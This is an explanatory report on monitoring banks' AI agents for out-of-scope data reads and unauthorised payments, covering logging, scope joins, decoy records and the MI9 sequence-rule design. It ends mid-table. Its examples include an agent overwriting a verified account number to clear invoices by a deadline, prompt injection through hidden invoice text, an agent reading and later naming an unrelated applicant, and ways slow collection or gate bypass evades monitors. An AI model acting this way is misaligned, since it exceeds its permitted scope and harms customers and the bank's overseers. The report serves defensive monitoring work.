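# Monitoring Language Models in Banks for Out-of-Scope Data Access and Unauthorised Payments

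## What a bank's language model can reach, and what counts as abnormal

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can give a bank a wrong answer, but it cannot open a customer's file or send money. A bank can give it these abilities by connecting it to internal systems. The model then becomes an AI agent, which plans steps and acts through tools with limited human involvement in each step. Banks can use agents to check a new customer's identity documents, look up account details for staff or prepare payments to suppliers.

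Monitoring an agent means recording what it reads and does, comparing that record with what the job required, and stepping in when the two differ. In a bank, the failures that matter most are the agent reading data it had no reason to read and starting a payment that nobody authorised. Banks have long used software to detect fraud by customers and outside criminals, and some of it now uses language models too. The monitoring described here checks the bank's own software instead.

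### The parts of a deployment

The agent is built around a language model. The bank gives the model standing instructions, which describe the job and its limits in ordinary language. A retrieval component searches the bank's documents and adds relevant passages to the text the model works from. Tools connect the model to other systems, such as a customer database, a mailbox or the payment system, and each request the model makes through a tool is a tool call. Those systems accept the call because it carries a credential, usually that of a service account (a login for software instead of a person). The agent acts on behalf of a clerk who typed a request or a scheduled process that runs every night.

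Larger deployments split the work among several agents that pass messages to each other. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes one such deployment, which checks the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product.

A model will usually follow an instruction such as "Only open records that belong to the current invoice", but the bank's access system enforces an entitlement whatever the model produces. An entitlement is a permission that this system grants to a person or an agent. Entitlements tend to be too broad. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, the role system was designed for human employees with job descriptions, and the bank's identity systems had no procedure for cutting a credential down to what one agent needs. Service accounts with permissions far beyond any single task became the default, and access reviews then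 found grants that no job role could justify.

That account covers one deployment and comes from its own builders. Brauchler (2026), in *AI Security in Financial Services*, reports similar problems from security assessments by the consultancy NCC Group: AI systems that keep credentials to internal applications, hold broader permissions than their purpose requires and have persistent access to customer or transaction data. He gives no counts, and NCC Group sells such assessments, so it remains unclear how common the problem is. The obvious cause is that giving an agent a broad existing account is quicker than working out the narrower access it needs.

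### From invoice to payment

Take an agent in a bank's accounts department that pays the bank's own suppliers. The example is invented, though its steps are ordinary ones.

1. An invoice arrives by email. The agent opens it and extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account.
2. The agent looks up the supplier in the bank's register, which holds account details that staff have verified.
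3. It fetches the purchase order and the delivery record and compares them with the invoice.
4. If the supplier's details have changed, the agent proposes an edit to the register or, with enough permission, makes it.
5. It creates a payment instruction with a payee, an amount and a date.
6. A clerk approves the instruction, or a preset rule does so for small sums, and the payment system releases the money.

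The agent reads data in the first three steps. Opening the invoice also brings text from outside the bank into the model's input. Money can move once the payment instruction exists, and it moves when the instruction is released. The edit to the supplier register is easy to overlook because it pays nobody, and a monitor that covers only the payment system would miss it. But the edit determines where every later payment to that supplier goes.

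The trace of a run is the ordered record of its inputs, retrieved data, tool calls, results and approvals. A bank can run an inline check before a tool call runs, or an after-the-fact check on the finished trace. An inline check can also place a hold, which pauses the action until a person or a further check releases it. Checking before the action matters a lot for payments, because money is hard to recover once it has been sent. Unneeded access to a record is often less urgent, because the worst harm usually comes later, if the data leaves the bank.

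Much of this job does not require a language model, because ordinary software can match invoices with purchase orders. For repetitive tasks, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends considering other solutions that may carry less risk than an agent, including dropping low-value processes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this guidance with five other government cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

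### Three meanings of "outside normal parameters"

People who want an alert when an agent goes "outside normal parameters" may have any of three tests in mind. The first is whether the action exceeds the agent's entitlements. The second is whether it exceeds the scope of the task, meaning the data and actions that the current task needs. The third is whether it differs from the baseline, a statistical description of how the agent normally behaves on that kind of task. The supplier agent can fail any one of these tests while passing the other two.

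Suppose the bank has just taken over a smaller firm, and an invoice arrives for goods that firm ordered. The agent tries to fetch the purchase order, as it does for every invoice. The task requires the document and the request looks routine, but the access system blocks it because nobody has extended the agent's permissions to the smaller firm's files. The request fails only the entitlement test, probably because of an administrative oversight.

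Now suppose the agent is processing an invoice from a stationery company and opens the register entry of a law firm instead. Its service account may read the whole register, so the entitlement test passes. One register lookup per invoice is also the usual pattern, so a baseline built on the number and type of calls shows nothing odd. Only the scope test fails: the law firm has nothing to do with the invoice. (A richer baseline, which also recorded whether the supplier on the invoice matched the supplier in the lookup, would catch this. What a baseline can detect depends on what the bank chose to measure.)

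In the last case, a supplier sends one invoice covering sixty purchase orders, when most invoices cover one or two. The agent fetches all sixty, which it has permission to do and must do to check the invoice. This burst of reading is harmless, even though it is unlike anything in the baseline.

Entitlement is the easiest of the three to test, because the access system already holds the list of permissions. It is also the weakest test when permissions are as broad as the ones above, because most bad actions will fall within them. Scope comes closest to what a bank cares about, but somebody has to write down what each task requires in a form that software can compare with a tool call. A baseline avoids that work because it is built from past runs, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than wrongdoing, and it becomes outdated. For example, after a model update the agent may permanently start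 reading one extra document per invoice. A lasting departure from the baseline like this is called drift, whether or not it is harmful.

### Five ways to the same bad payment

If the supplier agent sends money to an account the supplier does not own, the cause could be an error rather than an attack. The model may have misread a digit, or retrieval may have supplied an old version of the supplier's details. In the identity-checking deployment, an outdated policy in the document store led the agent to keep demanding verification from customers who no longer needed it. Guda and colleagues report that internal audit found this problem after adversarial testing had missed it.

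A second possibility is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in a document or message as an instruction. The invoice might contain a line in white type on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks. Brauchler reports finding instructions in whitespace, images and unusual characters during tests. A bank can reduce this risk by passing the model only a few extracted fields instead of the raw document, as the identity-checking system did. Its builders acknowledge that a crafted value in one of those fields can still reach the model.

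Staff can misuse the agent as well. A clerk who isn't allowed to edit the supplier register could ask an agent with that permission to do it. The register's log then shows the agent's service account, and the clerk's name appears only if the trace links the request to a person.

Somebody might also steal the service account's credential and call the payment system directly. The payment instruction would then have no matching agent run, because the model did not issue it. The agent may itself have leaked the credential. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, included identity and privilege abuse among the highlighted threats in its first top ten for agents (OWASP, 2025). According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the entry covers agents that unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak credentials they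 have inherited.

The remaining cause is a model that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. Suppose an agent has instructions to clear every overdue invoice by five o'clock. One invoice is stuck because its account number differs from the verified number in the register. The agent replaces the verified number with the one on the invoice, and the payment goes through. No attacker was involved, and the agent completed its task. CISA (2026), the American cyber-security agency, lists "emergent behaviors" among the new risks of agents, along with privilege escalation and gaps in accountability. This shortcut seems a fair example of such behavior.

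A monitor can hold a payment without identifying the cause. Investigators must identify it afterwards, because different causes need very different remedies. For example, correcting the document store will not help if a credential was stolen.

### Why payment-fraud checks may miss these cases

Fraud software typically scores a payment by its amount, timing and payee, and by the customer's past behaviour. A payment to the overwritten account number looks normal on all of these. The payer is the bank itself, the instruction comes from the usual service account, the amount matches a genuine invoice, and the payee matches the register because the agent has just changed the register. The evidence is in that earlier change, which the agent made to verified details minutes after an outside email arrived, with no call to confirm it. Brauchler describes the general problem as AI systems initiating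 actions that "appear legitimate to surrounding systems", and notes that later systems may carry on as though the decision were valid.

Out-of-scope reading escapes more completely still. It produces no payment, so there is nothing to score.

Fraud checks may well still stop a misbehaving agent's payment if it goes to an account with a bad history or is far above what the supplier normally receives. Human approval also helps, though less than one might hope. NCC Group's testers found interfaces that showed the reviewer one action while the model performed another. A clerk with hundreds of invoices to approve is also unlikely to spot a subtle manipulation.

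### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

Any monitor will miss some bad actions and flag some harmless ones. Suppose a bank replays 1,000 past actions through its monitor and already knows which were bad. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 actions are bad, and alerts are raised by 16 of those 20 and by 49 of the 980 harmless actions. The base rate, the share of all actions that are bad, is 2%. The detection rate, the share of bad actions that raise an alert, is 80%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that raise an alert, is 5%. Precision, the share of alerts that concern a bad action, is 16 of 65, or about 25%.

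Even with a 5% false positive rate, three out of four alerts in this table are false alarms because harmless actions are so much more common than bad ones. The real base rate of bad actions is probably far below 2%, which would make precision even lower. A bank usually has to plant test cases to estimate the detection rate, because nobody knows how many bad actions a live monitor has missed.

### How far banks have gone

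Estimating a base rate also requires a history of agent runs, and few financial firms can have a long one for payments. The best evidence for the United Kingdom is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which asked about agents in detail.

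Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The agents mostly support decisions that people make and execute. But 46% of firms had agents that execute actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval only for certain actions (the groups overlap). About two firms (2%) reported agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. An agent like the one in the supplier example is therefore still unusual.

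Oversight has not kept up even with this cautious use. Although 94% of the full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, DIGIT reports that only around half did each of ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic reviews. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) concludes that controls are stronger before deployment than after it. For agents, controls after deployment matter more, because out-of-scope reading only shows up in use. Bought-in systems are harder to oversee. For systems they had built themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers.

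The survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* noted when the survey opened, and firms reported on themselves. Its headline figures combine banks with insurers and investment firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participants and not the whole sector. It adds that both the respondents and the questions changed after the 2024 edition, so the reported rise in AI use from 75% to 86% of firms is hard to interpret. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, so a percentage of firms can be a poor guide to the number of agents running.

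Adoption was lower and monitoring weaker in a survey of banks alone. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 41% of whom said their bank used agents. Only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift in their AI models, and 42% lacked a defined way to switch off a model that crosses preset limits. FT Longitude did the research with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks. SAS also used the findings to argue for stronger governance, so some caution is sensible.

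British banks are moving towards uses with more at stake. According to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), NatWest, Lloyds and Starling had largely kept agents in the back office but were preparing trials with retail customers in late 2025. By October 2026, the FCA had told MPs that applications to its AI testing programmes had risen by roughly half in a year and included several pilots of payments by agents.

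## Access to customer records: logs and scope checks in an identity-checking agent

Guda and colleagues describe agents that carried out identity checks, known as "know your customer" checks, for an American lender. An agent that does this work sends no money, but it handles personal data in every case, so the deployment is a good example for working out how a bank can notice when an agent reads data outside its scope.

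### How the deployment worked

Before the lender used agents, automated rules and human reviewers handled about 100 cases a day, with a median of two to three days per case. The reviewers worked across several systems and left unstructured notes, so nobody could later reconstruct why the lender had referred or rejected some applicants. This was a legal problem because American lenders must give specific reasons when they reject an applicant, and those reasons must match the factors they actually used.

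In the new system, an orchestrating agent runs four other agents in a fixed order. They verify the identity document, fetch data from a credit bureau, check whether the policy on bank transfers applies, and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. The orchestrator combines their outputs to recommend passing, referring or rejecting the applicant, and gives reasons. People review the referred cases.

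The model sees only extracted fields, after software has removed the personal identifiers or replaced them with tokens. The key that links tokens to people stays inside the lender's controlled environment, because an outside supplier may be running the model. The agents reach their tools through a single layer built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data. The lender chose to inspect each request at this layer because agent software has no natural checkpoint between the model's decision and the tool's effect.

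### The five control invariants

Guda and colleagues condense their legal and security requirements into five "runtime control invariants", meaning properties that must hold in every case:

1. Case-bound continuity: every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case number. The entries also carry sequence numbers, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap.
2. Least-privilege tool access: an agent uses only the tools and capabilities that the lender allows for its role and workflow.
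3. Current-policy grounding: every step that depends on a policy uses a version that the lender has approved and that is in force at that moment.
4. Inference-boundary redaction: the model receives only structured fields, with personal identifiers removed.
5. Decision-evidence reconstruction: starting from the case number alone, an auditor can recover the tools, policy, redactions and factors behind the decision.

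Before each call runs, a gate in the tool layer checks the agent's authorisation, the boundary that the data would cross and the policy version. If a check fails, the gate refuses the call and logs the refusal, and the case goes to a person. If every check passes, the gate writes one log entry before the call and another afterwards, so a crash in between leaves an unmatched entry.

The second invariant covers tools and capabilities, so an agent with permission to look up customers satisfies it whichever customer it looks up. Guda and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which they call in-mandate misuse, where the agent uses a permitted capability for an inappropriate purpose. The case number is more useful for detecting out-of-scope reading, because the bank can compare each record with it.

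Guda and colleagues also prove that the final audit check marks a case "complete" exactly when all five invariants hold. They assume that every tool call passes through the gate, the log includes every field that the checks use, the permission lists are correct and nobody alters the log. They consider a call that bypasses the gate the main practical danger. Even if no call does so, a complete record can document a wrong decision.

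### What the evidence supports

Most of the production evidence is experience rather than measurement. Guda and colleagues report that roughly four in five cases finished the same day, while the rest went to human review and finished within a week. These are rounded figures from confidential records, with no sample size or comparison group. The gain in speed is plausible, but an applicant in the slower group could wait longer than the old median of two to three days. The figures also exclude people who never got into the system, and roughly one applicant in nine lacked the two working contact channels that login required.

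The paper's formulas for processing time contain no measured values. Its published reference code includes tests, but these run on invented applicants, so they check the logic and not the production system. The paper reports no detection rate or false positive rate for out-of-scope reading or anything else.

The reported failures are more informative, partly because people describing their own system have little reason to exaggerate them. One was the outdated policy that caused needless verification. Another was that the early tool logs, though good enough for debugging, did not include the case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant could not reliably find the calls that had led to the rejection. The fix was to require a case number on every call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. Internal audit could then reconstruct the whole chain for any case. A bank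 that sets this requirement before building its tools avoids having to change them later.

### What to log

The most detailed industry list comes from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), whose members wrote a catalogue of AI risks and controls for financial institutions. The third version of FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), dated 26 October, recommends logging:

- what users give the system, including prompts and uploaded files, where the bank may keep them and needs them
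- the queries that the system sends to internal and external data sources
- calls to and from the model and between services, with their results and authentication details
- authorisation successes and failures
- data that crosses a trust boundary, for example on its way to an outside supplier
- the versions of the models, datasets and software in use at the time

An earlier edition of this control, FINOS's *AI System Observability*, has the same list. The new version adds advice to record agent activity in an open format that works across suppliers. It also recommends leaving prompts and tool arguments out of the log unless the bank opts in.

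That default protects privacy, but it can prevent a scope check. The argument of a customer lookup is usually the customer number, and without it a monitor can tell that the agent looked somebody up but not whom. Guda and colleagues' log design has a similar gap, because its entry for a completed call holds hashes (short fingerprints) of the request and the response. An investigator can use a hash to check whether a stored copy has changed, but cannot read the customers' names from it.

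So the log needs some fields specifically for judging access. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording the user, the query and the document together, so that a bank can check each document against the user's authorised scope. In a customer database, the equivalent of the document is a set of records and columns. An entry might look like this (the case is invented):

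| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and step | 14:02:11, step 6 |
| Agent and versions | Identity agent 3, with model and software versions |
| Person acted for | Clerk 218 |
| Case number | K-2051 |
| Tool and purpose | Customer search, to find duplicate accounts |
| Authorisation | Allowed |
| Records returned | C-7714, C-3092, C-5580 |
| Sensitive columns returned | Date of birth, tax number |

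The workflow software should fill in the case number and the clerk in each log entry. If the agent supplied them, it could read the wrong file and attach a case number that made the access look legitimate. The list of records should come from the database and include everything the search returned, because a vague search can return far more than the agent needed.

The database's own access log can also reveal reads that bypassed the gate. If it contains a read by the agent's service account that is missing from the gate's log, the agent may have an unmonitored connection, or somebody may have stolen its credential. This comparison works only if both logs are trustworthy. FINOS recommends linking entries with cryptographic hashes, so that an outside auditor can detect tampering without special access to the operator's systems.

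### Checking one query

Suppose the applicant in case K-2051 is customer C-7714. The agent is looking for duplicate accounts, and C-3092 has the same name and date of birth as the applicant. C-5580 has no apparent connection with either of them. The bank can judge the search by joining the log entry to its list of entitlements, the case file and the history of similar cases.

#### Entitlements

The first join compares the returned records with those the agent may read and those clerk 218 may read. Without the check on the clerk's permissions, a clerk could use the agent to read restricted records, such as the accounts of the bank's own staff. FINOS recommends monitoring for such discrepancies between a user's entitlements and the data behind an answer.

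Here, both the agent and the clerk are allowed to read the whole customer table, so the search passes. Most improper reads will pass under permissions this broad. Mistakes in the permission list also carry over into the join.

#### The open case

The second join compares each record with the case file. C-7714 belongs to the applicant, and C-3092 fits the bank's rule for possible duplicates. C-5580 does not belong to the applicant or fit the duplicate rule, so the monitor raises an alert.

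*PrivacyPeek* (2026), a study of what agents read as well as what they disclose, includes a test that shows why this join matters. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 the role of a loan assistant at a bank and asked it for the status of Sarah Kim's application. The agent made six tool calls, including a text search that reached a pool of other applicants, where it read that a man named Omar Hassan had an unclear immigration status. The pool had an ordinary name, and nothing marked it as off-limits.

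The agent's answer about Kim did not mention Hassan, but when the researchers asked whether any applicant had an unclear immigration status, it named him. A monitor that checked only the first answer would have missed the problem. One that matched retrieved records to Kim's case would have caught it as soon as the search returned Hassan's record. This is a single case study, so it shows that an agent can read records outside its case, but not how often this happens.

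The case file can also help determine which columns the agent may read. *AgentRaft* (2026), a tool for finding excessive data sharing by agents, treats data as over-exposed if an agent passes it on when the user did not intend to share it and the task did not need it. AgentRaft has several language models vote on whether this has happened. For a routine job, a bank can instead write a fixed list of permitted columns, which takes less computation and gives the same result every time. If a duplicate check needs only names and dates of birth, the tax numbers in this search are out of scope even for the right customer.

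A bank can also run this join before the model receives the search results, and remove C-5580 from them. FINOS describes similar filtering for document searches, but based on the user's entitlements. Filtering is better than a later alert if the rule is reliable, but an unreliable rule may remove a record the agent needs, such as that of a guarantor nobody entered in the case file.

The case join has a serious weakness because it assumes that every case is genuine. A clerk who wants to read a neighbour's file could open a sham application in the neighbour's name, and every record would then match the case. To catch this, the bank has to check whether the case is genuine, for example by looking for an application that came from outside the bank.

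#### The usual number of records

The third join compares the number of records returned with the number in past searches of the same kind. Suppose 99% of duplicate checks return between one and four records. This search returned three, so it passes, even though one of the three was wrong.

The record count helps detect a different failure, the overly broad query. If the agent leaves the surname blank and receives 5,000 records, the monitor can raise an alert without knowing anything about the customers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* lists unusually broad queries as a warning sign and calls the practice "retrieval shotgunning". Counts also produce false alarms, because an applicant with a very common name will have many possible duplicates.

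### Slow collection over many cases

All three joins check one query at a time, so they can miss someone who collects a little data from each of many cases. For example, if the duplicate rule accepts near matches, such as a similar surname and the same year of birth, a clerk could word each request slightly too broadly and also obtain a stranger's record that fits the rule.

The remedy is to add up the strangers' records across cases. If there are 100 cases a day, as in the old identity-checking process, and legitimate duplicate checks return an average of 0.4 strangers' records per case, the normal total is 40 a day. One extra record per case would raise it to 140, which is hard to overlook.

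An agent that collects records slowly might take one extra record in every 20 cases, or five a day. If legitimate daily counts follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model for independent events) with a mean of 40, their standard deviation is the square root of the mean, or about 6.3. Five extra records are too few to stand out from that variation. Over 20 working days, the expected total is 800, with a standard deviation of about 28, and the 100 extra records are about 3.5 standard deviations above it. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total of the excess and raises an alert when it grows too large.

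Real counts will vary more than this model assumes, so detection would probably take longer. Detection also depends on how the bank groups the totals. Improper lookups by a clerk who handles a few cases a day may be invisible in the agent's total but obvious in that clerk's own total. If a faulty agent works for fifty clerks, the problem will be clearer in the agent's total than in any one clerk's, so the bank needs both. It should also count how many unrelated cases have involved access to the same customer's records, because some snooping targets one person rather than many.

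### Decoy records

A bank can create records for fictional customers, which an agent should never need to open for a legitimate task. If an agent opens one, the bank has a strong reason to investigate, regardless of which records the agent is permitted to open or how many it usually opens.

FINOS recommends a related technique for data that has left the bank. The bank plants harmless markers, called canary tokens, in the data it sends to AI models, then searches public and criminal websites for them. A decoy record can give a much earlier warning, because the alert comes when the agent reads the record inside the bank.

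Decoys work best against broad, indiscriminate reading, and they cannot catch a clerk who reads only a particular neighbour's file. If 100 of a bank's 100,000 records are decoys, an agent that reads *n* records at random will hit at least one decoy with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance is about 86% for 2,000 records, which an agent reading one extra record per case would reach in 20 days, and about 10% for the patient collector's 100 records.

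The fictional customers should look ordinary, but their records may then turn up in a legitimate search for similar names. It is therefore better to raise the alert when an agent opens the full record than when a search lists it. Backups and data migrations also access every record, so the bank has to exempt those jobs by name. It also has to keep the fictional customers out of credit files and official statistics.

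### Refusing requests that arrive without a context

Logs and decoys reveal an out-of-scope read after it has happened. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that blocks many such reads before they happen. The design is for cyber-security teams at financial firms, but the mechanism would also suit customer records.

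The system creates a "Security Context" at the start of every task, including scheduled jobs and tasks triggered by automatic alerts. This small data object names the organisation, the user and the user's role, lists the data, document collections and tools that the task may use, and has an expiry time. Nothing can change it while the task runs. One component may pass a narrower version to the next, but never a broader one.

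Every component checks the context before it retrieves a document, calls a tool, reads the agent's memory or shows something on screen, and refuses to proceed if the context is missing. In a common alternative, a request without a named user runs with all the permissions of the service account. The reference code from Guda and colleagues applies the same idea more narrowly, with tool servers that reject any call without a case number.

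The system logs each refused request and the rule it broke. A run of refused requests from one agent could come from a misconfiguration or be an early sign of prompt injection. Either way, the bank learns of the problem before the agent has read anything it shouldn't.

Fatouros and colleagues keep permissions out of the prompt. An organisation can describe its rules and contacts in a file that the model reads, but the file grants no access. FINOS also strongly advises against using instructions to the model to control access, because attackers can easily override them.

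The context has no field for a case number. For identity checks, a bank would have to define the permitted data case by case, so that the context for K-2051 covers only C-7714 and possible duplicates. A context that permits "customer records" would have let the agent read C-5580. Fatouros and colleagues say that the context cannot stop prompt injection through authorised documents, and they rely on other checks and human review for that.

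The researchers have also not yet tested the design. Their evaluation plan requires the system to refuse every forbidden request at every checkpoint.

### Logging the model's stated reasoning

Many models can write out their reasoning before they act. Logging this text is appealing because it seems to explain why the agent opened a particular record, which a list of tool calls does not show.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, published draft practices for AI adoption on 10 June and took comments until 22 July, according to its *Summary of document history* (2026). In its *Response to Consultation*, FINOS asks the FSB to replace "chain-of-thought logging" with the traceability of decisions and actions, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what it did. FINOS cites no experiment for this, but the concern is reasonable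 because the stated reasoning is more text from the same model, and nothing forces it to match the process that produced the action.

For production systems with significant business impact, FINOS's own framework recommends that the agent write out its reasoning before each tool call and that the bank log this reasoning. It also warns that some suppliers hide part of their models' reasoning, which makes a full record impossible. This version of the framework came out three months after the consultation closed, so FINOS still recommends a practice that it asked the FSB to drop. The two positions are compatible only if the bank treats the logged reasoning as a supplement, not as proof.

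Devin takes roughly that view in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, arguing that reasoning logs need corroboration from evidence about the decision itself. The FSB published its final report on 15 October. It warns that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and drops earlier guidance to treat AI as "synthetic employees", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). That is a good reason not to treat a reasoning log like a staff member's statement.

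Stated reasoning is still useful to investigators. If the log for K-2051 contained the sentence "The document asks me to retrieve the other applicant's file," that would point towards prompt injection, and the investigator would know to examine the document. If the reasoning contains an old policy rule, the investigator can check the policy store first. These leads can save hours, and the investigator can test each one against the trace.

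An innocent explanation deserves much less weight. If the agent wrote that C-5580 looked like a duplicate, the investigator should compare the two customers' details and ignore the explanation. Otherwise a mistaken or manipulated model could close alerts about itself. Investigators can use the agent's stated reasoning to open or direct an investigation, but they should not use it to close one.

The same caution applies to the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant. These must match the factors the lender actually used, and a fluent explanation from the model does not prove that they do.

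### The privacy cost of complete logs

A complete log of an identity-checking agent's activity would duplicate much of the customer database in a place that technicians and outside suppliers may be able to read. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* uses the term "secondary leakage" for cases where sensitive data reaches administrators or third parties through logs and caches, even though the agent discloses nothing to its user. Logging the model's reasoning makes the problem worse, because the model may repeat personal details anywhere in it, and software can't redact free text as reliably as a labelled field.

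Most of the checks above need only the customer number, the column names and the case number, not the contents of a record. Fatouros and colleagues likewise store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies wherever they can. This also makes deletion easier, because a bank that must erase a customer's details can do so at the source and leave the tamper-evident log intact.

Customer numbers are still personal data, so the bank can replace them with tokens in the everyday log. The joins then have to run inside the environment that holds the key linking tokens to customer numbers. In the identity-checking deployment, the bank would therefore be unable to send the log to an outside monitoring service that needs to identify the customers.

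Some investigations need the full text, particularly when the bank suspects prompt injection. A reasonable compromise is for the bank to encrypt prompts and retrieved passages and delete them after a few weeks unless an alert concerns them. If collection is slow, however, an investigation may start after the text has been deleted. For low-stakes uses with human oversight, FINOS accepts keeping almost no data if the danger of a leak outweighs the value of an audit. That would be hard to justify for an agent that reads customer files.

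The everyday log needs to be kept for longer. As Guda and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

The logs also record what clerks do, so staff should know that the bank keeps them and who may read them. Investigators need scope limits too. Anyone who opens the stored text for K-2051 should have an open investigation into K-2051, and the bank can check this with the same kind of join.

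## Rules over sequences of actions: the MI9 design from Barclays

The scope check on case K-2051 compared one tool call with one case file. A payments agent can pass every check of that kind and still do serious harm through the order of its calls. For example, the supplier agent is allowed to edit the register and to pay registered suppliers, but it should not change a supplier's account number and then pay that supplier before anyone has confirmed the new number.

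MI9 is a monitoring design that includes rules about the order of actions. Wang, Singhal and two colleagues first set it out in *MI9* in August 2025, and they later published a version in Risk.net, a trade publication. All four work in model risk management at Barclays, the function that checks whether a bank's models are fit to use. They write in their own names and present MI9 as a framework any institution could build. They do not report that Barclays runs it. Jason Tuo, one of the four, joined the bank as global head of AI governance in 2023. Barclays brought in firm-wide controls for generative AI about two and a half years later, according to *Barclays built a risk framework for GenAI from scratch*.

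The design has six components: a risk index, an event record, continuous authorisation, sequence rules, drift detection and graduated containment. Adapters translate each agent's events into a common format, and a central processor passes them to the components that check them. If a check fails, an escalation controller determines how far to restrict the agent.

### The risk index

The Agency-Risk Index decides how closely the bank supervises an agent. It covers three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability (how far the agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (how much it retains between sessions). Each dimension has four criteria, and the bank scores each criterion from 0 to 3, so a dimension can total at most 12. The index is the average of the three totals after dividing each by 12:

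ARI = ⅓ × (autonomy ÷ 12 + adaptability ÷ 12 + continuity ÷ 12)

The supplier agent might score as follows (the scores are invented):

| Dimension | Scores on the four criteria | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Planning 2, goal management 1, use of resources 2, decision authority 2 | 7 |
| Adaptability | Strategy 1, learning from results 0, response to new conditions 1, interaction 1 | 3 |
| Continuity | Memory 2, carrying context between sessions 1, tracking of state 1, accumulated knowledge 1 | 5 |

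The supplier agent's index is 15/36, or about 0.42, which puts it in the second of four tiers. The first three tiers have upper limits of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

That seems low for software that can send money. The index measures how independent and adaptable an agent is, not how large its payments are. Even human approval has little effect on the index. If a clerk had to approve every action, decision authority would fall to 0 and the index to 13/36, or 0.36. If the agent needed no approval, the index would rise to 16/36, or 0.44. Both agents would be in the second tier, although a bank would want to treat them very differently.

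MI9 considers money later, when the controller chooses a restriction. An example table in the paper sorts the potential loss into bands (under $10,000, up to $100,000, and above) and records whether the action is reversible. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) includes these factors from the start, which is the better approach for payments. Its tiers depend mainly on what the agent may do and what a failure would cost, while autonomy only amplifies the result. The paper gives "autonomous transactions" as an example of the highest tier. Model-risk executives at several large banks reviewed the scheme.

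The paper also doesn't make clear how the index would change while an agent runs. In one of its examples, a customer-support agent starts rewriting refund policies and the agent's index rises to 0.71. But the scores come from a list of capabilities that the bank draws up beforehand, and rewriting a policy does not change that list. The formula also cannot produce 0.71 from whole-number scores, since 25 points give 0.69 and 26 give 0.72.

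### Recording events and changing permissions

MI9 records three kinds of event. Action events are tool calls and requests for access. Coordination events include messages between agents, the creation of sub-agents and requests for human help. Cognitive events are steps inside the agent's process, such as starting a plan, setting a goal or reading from memory. Each entry also includes the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy that applies.

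Wang and colleagues consider the cognitive events most important, arguing that most violations begin with these events, which ordinary monitoring software does not record. How many of them a bank can record depends on how it built the agent. Some agent software lets a monitor attach to each internal step, while software that only wraps a supplier's interface exposes little beyond the tool calls.

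A cognitive event also exists only if the agent's software treats the step as a separate operation. For example, the supplier agent overwrites a verified account number to clear an invoice by five o'clock. Its goal of clearing overdue invoices stays the same throughout, so there is no new goal to record. The evidence is the edit to the register, which is an ordinary action event.

Continuous authorisation uses the record to reconsider an agent's permissions during a run, whereas most access systems set permissions at login or from a fixed role. Under MI9, a retail banking agent that tries to change system settings loses its administrator rights and keeps only read access, because the attempt does not match its goal. MI9 also tracks the permissions that an agent passes to sub-agents. An authority table limits who may delegate what, each delegation expires, and a change of goal that would raise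 the agent's risk tier needs explicit permission.

MI9 can withdraw access in response to something that happens halfway through a task, unlike the fixed Security Context that Fatouros and colleagues propose. However, its decisions depend on a correct account of what the agent is currently trying to do. An agent under prompt injection may keep the same stated goal while it sends money to an attacker, so a comparison with that goal would reveal little. A bank could use both designs, with the Security Context as a fixed outer limit on access and MI9 to narrow access further during the task.

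### The transfer rule as a state machine

A sequence rule in MI9 has three parts: an event that triggers the rule, the events that must follow and a time limit. The software turns each rule into a finite-state machine, a small program that is always in one of a fixed list of states and changes state only when a specified event occurs. Wang and colleagues give a rule for bank transfers that needs a second person's approval:

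| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent calls the bank transfer tool | Waiting for approval |
| Waiting for approval | A manager approves within 60 seconds | Accepted |
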